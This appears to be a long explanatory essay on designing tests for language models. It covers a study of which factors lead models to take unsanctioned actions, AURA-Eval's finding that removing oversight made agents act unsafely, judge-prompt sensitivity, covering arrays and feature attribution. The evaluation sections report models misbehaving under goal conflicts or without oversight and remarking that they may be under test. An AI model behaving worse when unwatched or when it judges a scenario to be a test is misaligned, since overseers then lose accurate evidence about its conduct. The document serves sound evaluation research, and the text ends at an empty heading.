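Järviniemi and colleagues checked only a few interactions, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the factors' separate effects. That may be true on average, but the study doesn't establish it. They tested whether action efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions or when it had particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions.

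### Which factors mattered

Goal instructions, goal conflicts and the instructions about misalignment and independence had the largest effects. The researchers had predicted that goal instructions and conflicts would increase unsanctioned acts. In the cases where one of these clearly changed a model's behavior in a given environment, it did so 92% of the time.

Action efficacy had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating what their misbehavior would achieve. But the goal conflicts often ran over several paragraphs, while the sign that an action would be useless could be a single calendar entry. The models may have missed it. Different levels of this factor might have produced a larger effect.

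The names of the reasoning tags hardly mattered, though SCRATCHPAD_REASONING had a small but detectable effect on the most capable models. Some researchers had suspected it would, because the name is common in published safety tests.

Increasing the amount of irrelevant filler made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. It made almost no difference to Google's models and had mixed effects on OpenAI's.

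To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the predictions by 60 units, the other factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 if they enter the regression first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they enter last. The average is 55, so their share is 55%. Across the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors' actual share was slightly over half, and for most models it fell between 30% and 70%.

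The researchers say they aren't sure how to interpret these numbers. One reason for caution is that the strategic share depends on which other factors are on the list. If they had replaced the dates and tag names with more influential instructions, that share would have fallen without any change in the models.

The strategic share also depends on which environments are included. The researchers thought an unsanctioned act could easily be innocent in four of them. When they left these out, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, and so did the strategic share. Much of the original effect came from the computer chip environment, where the newest Claude models often asked the user for confirmation instead of sending the email. The study's clearest trend, that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflicts, therefore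 depends heavily on that one environment.

Clark's criticism of psychologists who generalized from a few words applies here too, because several of the 11 environments are variations on the same story and only six are really different.

Some models also remarked, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 said or considered this in 30% of the scanned transcripts, and the rate ranged from 2% to 69% across environments. The researchers fitted the same kind of regression to these remarks for three Claude models. Goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds of a remark, less than the researchers had expected, and oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size. The data were too weak to show whether the remarks were associated with more or less misbehavior, so some factors may have affected behavior partly by making a scenario look like a test.

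### Circular analysis

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned acts, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared. This risks circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes as using the same data first to choose what to analyze and then to draw conclusions about it. In the paper's example, researchers sort neurons by how active they are before a treatment. Even if the treatment does nothing, the quiet neurons are more active afterward and the busy ones less active, because some of the extreme first readings were due to chance (an effect called regression to the mean).

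The same thing can happen to people who test language models. Suppose testers write 20 versions of a scenario in which a company threatens to shut a model down. The model actually misbehaves in 2% of runs of every version, with or without the threat. If the testers run each version 50 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version will show three or more failures, a rate of at least 6%. If they then remove the threat from that version and run it again, they see a rate of about 2%, so the threat seems to have tripled the rate.

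The testers would catch this mistake if they did fresh runs with the threat still in place. A subtler problem would remain if the rewriting really did make the model misbehave, but only with the exact text the testers had tuned. Removing the threat would then lower the rate of misbehavior, but removing some harmless paragraph might lower it just as much, so the testers would have no good reason to conclude that the model was acting to preserve itself.

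Järviniemi and colleagues took sensible precautions. They tried each rewrite on randomly drawn combinations of levels, not just the combination they thought most likely to cause trouble. They also chose the models for these trials at random and registered their analysis plan in advance. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend fixing the criteria beforehand or using separate data for choosing and testing.

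These precautions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Three-quarters of the trial combinations included a goal conflict, so the researchers got more feedback on how a rewrite worked with a conflict than without one. This could exaggerate the effect of conflicts, though they doubt it did so by much. The environments were also still designed to produce bad behavior. AISI says such research is often criticized for this, since finding a behavior by searching for it doesn't show how common it is in real use.

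### What the regression leaves out

The regression can't estimate the effect of a variable that isn't in it. All 11 environments are office tasks in English, for example, so the study can't show whether the 12 factors would have the same effects in a hospital or in Swahili.

If an unlisted variable did vary, testers can at least notice that something is missing. Järviniemi and colleagues randomly selected earlier runs for a few models and environments and repeated each one 29 times with the same settings. If one setup produces an unsanctioned act in 28 of 30 runs and another in 2 of 30, some difference between the setups must explain the gap, and a good regression should predict it.

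A regression on the 12 factors often explained much less of these differences than a larger one that also included each environment's own variables and the specific goal the model received. Even the larger regression explained only about half of the predictable variation on average. The rest could come from interactions or from variables in neither regression. One model reviewed transcripts of other AI runs, and the researchers think the random choice of transcripts had a large effect on it.

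The researchers varied the environment-specific variables to make the tests more diverse, but left them out of the main analysis and reported their effects in an appendix. Minor changes, such as rephrasing the user's request, made almost no difference. But the models' behavior depended heavily on how serious the instructions said a problem had to be before the models should report it, and on whether a security alert sounded theatrical. Neither variable is among the 12, although both affected the behavior the study was meant to explain.

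A list that has to fit every environment will tend to exclude variables like theatrical alerts, which make sense only in environments with alerts. Such a list also limits the number of environments. Järviniemi and colleagues found it hard to write scenarios in which all 12 factors made sense, and they think this was the main obstacle to including more kinds of scenario. With a shorter list, a tester could have covered more situations for the same effort.

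### Oversight in a different evaluation

Action oversight was one of the weaker factors in AISI's study, but another 2026 study suggests that it would be a mistake for evaluators to drop it from their next list.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) took six factors from methods for assessing disaster risks and security threats, including how many people or things an action affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether anyone can stop it before it takes effect. The study started with 157 records of AI agents using tools such as email and smart-home controls. Language models edited one factor at a time, and a panel of models checked that the other relevant properties had stayed the same. The model under test then chose the agent's next action.

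Among requests that an agent couldn't safely carry out as asked, an edit that removed oversight turned a safe response into an unsafe one in 45 of 86 cases (52.3%), while an edit that increased the scale of the action did so in 14 of 78 (17.9%). These figures pool nine models, none of which contributed more than 14 cases to either total. Removing oversight made Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses unsafe in two of ten cases, and those of Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, in eight of nine.

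Some of these changes may be regression to the mean. The researchers counted only cases in which the first response was safe, and a few of those might have turned unsafe on a second try without any edit. But chance should affect both factors about equally, and the figure for scale is much lower, so chance probably can't explain most of the effect of oversight.

A more serious concern is that an edit can change several things at once. In one original scenario, a user asks an agent to check a customer list for sensitive data before sharing it with a marketing agency. Eight of nine models handled this safely. In the edited version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and is then unavailable, and all nine models shared the list. The edit removes the agent's chance to ask, but it also gives permission and makes the data sound harmless. Most of the models repeated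 the user's description when explaining their decision, so that phrase may have contributed as much to the effect as the lack of oversight.

Oversight also means different things in the two studies. In AISI's environments, it usually meant that people would review the model's actions, sometimes only afterward, while in AURA-Eval it meant that someone could stop the action in time. Testers who borrow a factor from an earlier study therefore need to check its levels, and preferably the actual text, before they rely on the reported effect.

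Comparing each edited scenario with its original was also important. The models acted unsafely in an average of 60% of the scenarios without oversight and 57% of those with increased scale. A tester who saw only the edited versions would have concluded that the two factors mattered about equally. Shang and colleagues did not test combinations of factors, so we can't tell from their results whether removing oversight has a larger effect when an action also affects many people.

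### The judge's instructions

Both studies used language models as judges to decide which actions were unsafe or unsanctioned. Testers normally write one set of instructions for the judge and keep it fixed, so the wording of those instructions may be another hidden variable. The wording can change the result of the evaluation even though it can't change what the target model does.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected answers from six models to 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers with each of 12 prompts that all defined harm the same way. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

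Zhang chose two factors to vary: whether the judge assessed an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and whether the prompt described the judge as an experienced safety expert. On average, these changed the measured rate by about 3 and 1.5 points, respectively. Zhang also wrote three wordings of each combination that were meant to be equivalent, but switching between them changed DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. The rate was 21.1% with a prompt that began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". With only one wording for each combination, Zhang could have mistaken effects of phrasing for effects of the two planned factors.

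The problem was much smaller for some models and topics. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points. The rate for copyright requests differed by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category changed by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so the study shows that the results differed between prompts but not which results are right.

A judge that is equally strict in every test distorts a comparison between two levels of a factor less than it distorts a single failure rate. This is an advantage of studying changes in behavior, as AISI did. The comparison can still be misleading if the judge's accuracy depends on a factor. For example, a judge that overlooks bad actions in long transcripts would make filler seem to improve the target model's behavior. Testers can check for this without running the target model again by judging the saved outputs with several prompts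 and having people label those that receive different verdicts.

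## What does combinatorial testing guarantee, and over which variables?

AISI's researchers drew combinations of their 12 factors at random because there were far too many to test. Combinatorial testing instead selects a small set of tests that together include every combination of values for any small group of factors.

Testers call such a set a covering array. It has strength t if, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears in at least one test. Testing with an array of strength 2 is called pairwise testing. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to checking a cockpit full of on-off buttons. Nobody can try every configuration, but a few well-chosen ones cover all four combinations of any two buttons.

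### Six tests for the loan model

The bank's testers ran all 64 combinations of their six factors, but six tests are enough to cover every pair of levels. The table shows six such tests, with two more columns for tone and length, which the testers left out.

| Test | Gender | Ethnicity | Age | Religion | City | Typos | Tone | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Black | 60 | Muslim | Detroit | Yes | Informal | Long |
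| 2 | Woman | Black | 60 | Muslim | Boston | No | Formal | Short |
| 3 | Woman | White | 30 | Christian | Detroit | Yes | Informal | Short |
| 4 | Man | Black | 30 | Christian | Detroit | No | Formal | Long |
| 5 | Man | White | 60 | Christian | Boston | Yes | Formal | Long |
| 6 | Man | White | 30 | Muslim | Boston | No | Informal | Short |

Tests 1 and 3 have a woman with typos, test 2 has a woman without, test 5 has a man with typos, and tests 4 and 6 have a man without, so every combination of gender and typos appears at least once. The same is true for any other two columns.

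In test 1 of the array, every factor has its first level. In the other five tests, each factor has its first level exactly twice and its second level three times, with a different pair of first-level tests for each factor. Any two factors therefore have their first levels together in test 1. Because their pairs differ, each factor also has its first level in some test where the other has its second. The two pairs cover at most four of the five tests, so both factors have their second level in at least one test.

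There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so six tests are enough for up to ten factors with two levels each. Serra and colleagues explain that, in general, N tests can cover all pairs for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) such factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five tests are therefore enough for four factors, and ten tests are enough for 126.

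Adding tone and length to the bank's six factors therefore requires no extra tests. Test 1 is both informal and long, so the model rejects it and the testers see the fault. If they leave out tone and length and write everything in short, formal prose, the model accepts all six applications, just as it accepted all 64. They then miss the fault, because the guarantee covers only combinations of the listed factors.

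Even for listed factors, combinatorial testing can have only a small advantage over random testing. If testers set tone and length by coin flip in six tests, they have an 82% chance of including an informal, long application. The array always includes one. The advantage grows when testers want complete coverage of many combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an example with ten factors at four levels each, in which an array covers every combination of levels for any three factors in 151 tests, while random testing needs more than 900.

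When the model rejects test 1, the testers still don't know why. The application contains 28 pairs of levels, and 19 of them also occur in applications that the model accepted. That leaves nine pairs that could have caused the rejection. To find the cause, the testers run eight more tests, each changing one property of the rejected application. The model accepts the application if they make it formal or short, and still rejects it after any other change.

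### Faults that need three conditions

Now suppose the model wrongly rejects an application only when it is informal, long and from a 30-year-old. The one informal, long application in the table comes from a 60-year-old, so all six tests pass even though tone, length and age are all on the list. Another six-test array might catch this fault but would miss others, because three factors with two levels have eight combinations and six tests leave out at least two.

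An array of strength 3 would be certain to catch it. Kuhn and colleagues give one that covers ten two-level factors in 13 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. The number of tests grows in proportion to v<sup>t</sup> log n, where v is the number of levels of each factor, t is the strength and n is the number of factors. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, but adding levels or raising the strength requires many. Three of AISI's factors have eight levels each, so an array for that list would need at least 8 × 8 = 64 tests at strength 2 and 512 at strength 3.

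These guarantees also assume that a harmful combination causes a failure every time. Conventional software often behaves that way, but a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the loan model rejected only 30% of informal, long applications, the six tests would have a 30% chance of exposing the fault, because only test 1 contains both properties. The testers would have to run the whole array nine times, or 54 tests, to raise the chance above 95%.

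### How many factors do failures involve?

Testers can never know in advance what strength they need, so they rely on experience with earlier failures. Most of the evidence comes from studies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues report the cumulative share of failures that a given number of conditions could trigger:

| Software | 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
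|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software, while those in the other systems arose naturally. Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. Pairwise testing would still have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures in these systems.

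The table's NASA figures come from 329 error reports that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analyzed in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). Its medical figures come from 342 device recalls, only 109 of which had enough detail to show how many conditions the failure required. Failures with complicated causes may be harder to describe, so the usable recalls could make failures look simpler than they are. The data also include only failures that somebody noticed. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

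A failure can also depend on conditions outside the input, such as timing or what else the computer is running. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff conclude in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (2016) that combinatorial testing can reliably locate the bugs behind such failures only if those conditions are present during the tests.

One plausible reason conventional software follows the interaction rule is that programmers write explicit conditions, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", which rarely mention many variables. In 7,685 such conditions from aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. This explanation doesn't apply to language models, which have no comparable list of conditions. A language model computes each word of its answer from all the text before it, using numbers set in training.

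The rule might still hold for another reason, and some evidence suggests that it does for averages. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured the accuracy of five models after one or two changes to their inputs and used the results to predict accuracy after three or four. One of the five, RoBERTa, had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing after the researchers introduced synonyms and typos and changed contractions and punctuation. The overall predictions were off by less than 7%, although the error reached 10.9 percentage points for one group of tests that combined three fairly strong changes.

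This suggests that rare, complicated interactions contribute little to a model's average accuracy. But a good prediction of the average doesn't show which inputs will fail. If each of 1,000 questions fails under a different unusual combination of changes, accuracy under every combination can still be close to 100%.

### Synonyms and the order of answers

Covering arrays are easy to apply to text that can be divided into factors. *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023) treats each word in a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as levels. It uses pairwise arrays to test two older models, T5 and LLaMA, on new versions of yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a standard benchmark. A sentence with five replaceable words and three choices for each has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 versions, but 15 are enough to cover every pair of choices.

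The method assumes that each new sentence keeps the meaning of the original, so the original answer remains correct. This is risky because synonyms are rarely interchangeable in every context. If a replacement changes the meaning, a different answer may be correct, but the testers will record it as a failure.

Changing the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question avoids this problem. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, using questions from the MMLU benchmark and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. They tested six of the 24 possible orders of four answers, chosen so that any three answers appear in every possible order relative to one another. They counted a question as failed if the model gave a different answer from its original one under any of the six orders.

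The lowest failure rate was still 21%, in marketing, where the model had answered 88% of the questions correctly in their original order. The highest was 98%, in algebra. For four subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 alternative orders. In business ethics, the six orders exposed 63 of the 70 questions that were sensitive to order, or 90%. In the other three subjects, they exposed 78%, 88% and 100%.

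It's not clear how much of this success comes from the array. If 6 of the 23 alternative orders change the answer to a question, six orders chosen at random have an 88% chance of including at least one that does. The study compared the array with all 23 orders but not with random sets of six. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so some of the apparent sensitivity to order was due to chance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that arrays for language models may need to contain each combination several times.

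### Blurred photos and mistyped questions

A much larger experiment lets us compare covering arrays with other ways of choosing tests. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions and changed the images in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the text in five ways (typos, hits on neighboring keys, confusions such as 0 for o, irregular spacing and punctuation, and random capitals). Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all kept their meaning.

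Each type of change had four strengths, so every question had 20 versions with only the image changed and 20 with only the text changed. Combining these gave 20 × 20 = 400 versions with both changed. The researchers ran all of these versions and the originals on four openly available models, BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, which produced 2.6 million answers. These models have only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may fail less often.

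Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and in all 40 versions with a single change. Qwen3-VL did so for 658. Qwen2.5-VL failed 28.7% of its 540 questions in at least one version that combined changes, and Qwen3-VL failed 25.8% of its 658. Testing one change at a time would have missed these failures. The share was 21% for LLaVA-1.5 and 61% for BLIP-2, though BLIP-2's figure is based on only 145 questions.

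In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the text contained a few confused characters, but it answered "Brown" with both changes.

Only about 0.5% of the Qwen models' joint answers to these questions were wrong, but a quarter of the questions can still be affected because each has 400 chances to fail. The failures were concentrated in particular questions. More than 20% of all the questions failed in two or more versions, whereas fewer than 5% would have if the same number of affected questions had resulted from failures scattered at random.

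Wan and Wang also checked whether the failures were real. When they reran every failure for the two Qwen models, about 90% occurred again. Of the affected questions, 97% for Qwen2.5-VL and 95% for Qwen3-VL failed again in at least one version. They then reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single grading error would matter most, and upheld 57 after settling disputes about wording and format.

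Testing only the strongest changes saves effort but can miss failures. For each of the 25 pairs of image and text changes, a tester could run only the version with both changes at full strength. Among the questions that passed all 25 tests, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL still failed in some weaker version.

### Why covering pairs differs from finding failures

With all 400 results in hand, Wan and Wang could replay different test plans and count how many of the affected questions each would have found. These are the results for 25 joint tests per question:

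| How the testers choose 25 joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The learned order ranks combinations by how often they caused failures in the other models and on different images. The covering arrays beat random choice by 9 to 13 points, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest changes first.

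The arrays had four factors: the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength. As guaranteed, every pair of levels appeared at least once. But 25 tests can include each of the 25 pairs of types only once, so each pair is tested at only one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. The "Black" question failed in only four versions, all among the 16 that combined blur with confused characters. A pairwise array therefore has roughly a one-in-four chance of exposing the failure.

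That failure depends on all four factors at once, and only the full set of 400 versions covers every combination of four. On average, an affected Qwen question failed in about seven of the 400 versions. Unlike the other two plans, a covering array doesn't prioritize the combinations most likely to cause failures. Strong changes tend to cause more failures than weak ones, and models tend to share weaknesses. Blur with neighboring-key errors was the worst pair for both Qwen models.

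A single level can also cover different changes to the text. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so the typos at strength 3 may be in different words from those at strength 2. If a typo in one crucial word makes the model fail, the typo's position is a hidden variable, and even all 400 versions include only a few of its possible values.

In conventional software, coverage is a better guide. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, and found that the share of value combinations in a set was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. But even in conventional software, two arrays of the same strength can exercise different amounts of code. Czerwonka generated 100 arrays of each strength for several Windows programs in *On Use of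 Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*. For one program, 24 of the 100 arrays of strength 3 exercised less of the code than the worst array of strength 2.

The learned order is the best choice in Wan and Wang's comparison, but collecting the other models' results from scratch takes about 330,000 to 420,000 queries, so the method mainly suits testers who already have results from earlier models. It also puts weaknesses that are new to the latest model late in the order, so a tester who can run only a few tests will miss them. No order can reveal the effect of a rotated photo or a question in Swahili, because neither is among the 400 versions.

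### Shortening a long list of candidates

Adding factors to a pairwise array requires few extra tests, so testers can include a variable even if they only slightly suspect it matters. Experts or a language model might propose the candidates. But testers have to find out which variables matter before they can study the effects closely, with several levels and repeated runs.

In 1946, R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs for estimating the effects of many factors in few runs. One design tests 11 two-level factors in 12 runs. It starts with a particular row of 11 settings, shifts the row by one place for each of the next ten runs, and adds a final run with every factor at its low level. Each factor is then high in six runs and low in six, and each of the four high-low combinations of any two factors appears in three runs. To estimate a factor's effect, the testers subtract the failure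 rate in its six low runs from the rate in its six high runs, which cancels out the separate effects of the other factors.

Suppose the bank adds three candidate factors to the eight in the table and tests all 11 this way. The original flaw, rejecting applications that are both informal and long, causes rejections in three of the 12 runs. All three rejected applications are informal and long, so tone and length each have an effect of 3/6 − 0/6 = 50 percentage points. The other nine factors each show an effect of 17 points in one direction or the other, because three rejections can't divide evenly between two levels. The testers would correctly choose tone and length for further study.

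Suppose instead that the model follows an exclusive-or rule. It rejects applications that are either informal or long, but accepts those that are both or neither.

| Rule for rejection | Effect of tone | Effect of length | Effect of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal and long | 50 points | 50 points | 17 points up or down |
| Informal or long, but not both | 0 points | 0 points | 33 points up or down |

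Under this rule, the model rejects half of the informal applications (the short ones) and half of the formal ones (the long ones), so neither tone nor length has an effect on average. Their interaction instead makes the nine irrelevant factors appear to have effects. A tester who kept the factors with the largest effects would discard tone and length, the only two that matter.

AISI's regression had the same weakness, because it also estimated each factor's separate effect. In this case, the testers can guard against it with little effort by taking any rejected application and changing one property at a time. The model accepts the application if its tone or length is changed, but not if anything else is.

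Another way to shorten the list is to change many properties together and keep halving the group. The testers start with an application that the model accepts and change all the candidate properties. If the model now rejects it, they go back to the original and change only half of them. If the model still rejects it, the cause is in that half. Otherwise, they search the other half. If a single property is responsible, this method finds it among 64 candidates in six rounds.

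Halving can fail when two properties together are responsible. Suppose the testers start with a short, formal application and divide the eight properties into two groups, one with gender, ethnicity, age and tone, and the other with religion, city, typos and length. The model rejects the application when they change all eight properties. It accepts the application when they change only the first group, which makes it informal but keeps it short, and when they change only the second, which makes it long but keeps it formal, so neither test shows that its group contains a responsible property.

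Testers who compare these results with the first test will realize that the cause must involve both groups. They can then keep the second group changed while they halve the first, which identifies tone in two tests. Next, they can keep tone changed while they halve the second group, which identifies length in two more. Delta debugging, a method that Andreas Zeller developed in the late 1990s to find which edits had broken a program, handles such cases this way. Testers who never change both groups together won't learn that the cause involves both. Changes within a group can also cancel out, for instance if informal wording makes a rejection more likely and mentioning the applicant's family makes it less likely.

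### False discoveries

Testing a long list of variables also produces false alarms. If testers check 100 variables that have no effect, and count a result as significant when chance would produce it 5% of the time, they can expect about five false discoveries. If they require much stronger evidence for every variable, they will miss more real effects. A common compromise is to control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

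The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Testers compute a p-value for each variable, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the variable had no effect. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, where q is the false-discovery rate they are willing to accept. They then report the variables with the k smallest p-values.

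With 100 variables and a rate of 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.002 and 0.006, the first three are within their limits and the fourth isn't. If no later p-value is within its limit, the testers report three variables. With a simple 5% threshold, they would also report the fourth, and probably several others that had no effect.

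Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, applied this procedure to test which parts of an input a model uses. They replaced one part with many plausible alternatives and checked whether the original output was extreme compared with the outputs for the alternatives. The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. In their simulations, the procedure kept false discoveries at the intended rate.

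For a language model, testers must also separate the effect of a change from the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one, and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They then pool the answers and repeatedly split them into two random groups. If few random splits produce a difference as large as the one between the original and changed prompts, the change probably had an effect.

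This requires several answers per variable. With five answers to each version, the ten answers can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the smallest p-value the testers can rely on is about 1/252, or 0.004. A single real effect among 100 variables needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to pass the procedure above, so the testers need at least seven answers to each version.

Controlling false discoveries does not prevent misses. Under the exclusive-or rule, tone has no average effect, so testers who compare only average rejection rates would miss it however many tests they ran. Rauba and colleagues' method would detect tone in that case, because it compares two versions of one application with the same length. But with the bank's original flaw, it would miss tone if the testers started from a short application.

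## Can feature attribution show testers what to vary?

A covering array includes only variables that testers have already thought of. Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its estimated contribution to the output, might point testers to variables they haven't considered.

### Three ways to score an input

Occlusion is the simplest method. It removes one part of the input and measures how much the output changes:

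a<sub>i</sub> = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Here x is the input and f(x) is a number that describes the output, such as the probability of rejection. In text, the parts are usually tokens (words or pieces of words), and a blank token often replaces the missing one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a neutral input, adds the parts of the real input one at a time, and records how much the output changes when part i arrives. The score is the average change over all possible orders:

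φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The input has n parts, and the sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out part i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. Calculating exact Shapley values for the eight properties of the bank's applications requires the output for all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations. This is the exhaustive test that a covering array lets testers avoid, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

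Integrated gradients move from a neutral input x′ to the real input x in small steps. This is possible with text because a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which software can change gradually. At each step, the method measures how quickly the output changes as part i changes (the gradient), and then it adds up the results:

a<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

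Testers need the model's weights to compute gradients, but only its outputs to compute occlusion scores or Shapley values. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both "complete", meaning their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

### Scores for the loan model

Let f be 1 if the bank's model rejects an application and 0 if it accepts it. On a short, formal application, occlusion gives tone and length each a score of zero, because changing either one alone leaves f at 0.

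On an informal, long application, changing either property reverses the decision, so occlusion gives each of them full credit. Shapley values give each of them half the credit if the neutral version is short and formal. When the two properties are added to that version one at a time, the rejection occurs only after the second is added, and each property is second in half of the possible orders.

Now suppose the model instead rejects any application that is informal, long or both. These are the scores for an informal, long application under each rule:

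| Rule for rejection | Occlusion: tone | Occlusion: length | Shapley: tone | Shapley: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal and long | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Informal, long or both | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Under the new rule, either property is enough for a rejection, so removing only one doesn't change the decision. Testers who relied on occlusion would therefore discard both. Shapley values avoid that mistake, but they are the same under both rules. Rewriting the application in formal prose would get it accepted only under the original rule, so testers can't predict the effect of that change from Shapley values.

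Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to complete methods that also treat features separately when a model adds up their effects, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks, testers using these scores alone aren't guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input.

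For example, suppose a model uses only income. Its approval score is 0.5 at the neutral income of $30,000, falls to 0.2 at $40,000 and rises back to 0.5 at $50,000. For an applicant who earns $50,000, a complete method must give income an attribution of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though a slightly lower income would reduce the approval score.

The theorem describes the worst case, but the researchers also tested both methods on networks they trained on real tables and images. Both methods were little better than guessing at identifying influential features. The researchers recommend that once testers know which question they want to answer, they query the model directly with changed inputs.

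The choice of neutral input matters too. SHAP, a popular version of Shapley values, can compare an application with many real ones instead of a single neutral version. The bank's model rejects 2% of sound applications in use and accepts the short, formal one, so tone and length split a score of −0.02 equally, and every irrelevant property gets zero. A precise enough calculation would therefore identify both variables from an application that the model accepts, but only if tone and length are among the parts scored and the comparison applications vary in both.

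### Why word scores can miss tone and length

If nobody has listed tone and length, the testers will probably score individual words. Suppose the model treats an application as informal if it contains at least five slang words and as long if it has at least 500 words. It rejects a 900-word application that contains 20 slang words. Deleting any single word leaves the application both informal and long, so occlusion gives all 900 words a score of zero.

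Shapley values hardly help, because they give "gonna" about the same score as "the". When the words are added in random order, the fifth slang word nearly always comes before the 500th word overall, so the 500th word nearly always tips the decision. Every word is equally likely to be 500th, so each gets a score of about 1/900.

Scoring larger units can make the results easier to read. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, score meaningful parts of a programming request, such as the task description or a rule about capital letters. When they added parts they knew had no effect on the output, their method gave those parts very low scores. But the units have to suit the variable, and some variables, such as tone and length, don't belong to any one sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out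 that methods that work with larger units require the analyst to choose the level of detail in advance.

Removing words also creates text that the model may never have seen in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model that learns the sentiment of single words. Occlusion scores a word by comparing the model's output for that word with its output for a blank token. The training data never contained a blank, so the output for the blank, and therefore the score, depends largely on the model's prior (the tendencies it had before it learned this task) and on the training settings. Hase et al. propose including blanked-out text in training, but testers who receive a finished model can't do this.

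### From scores to tests

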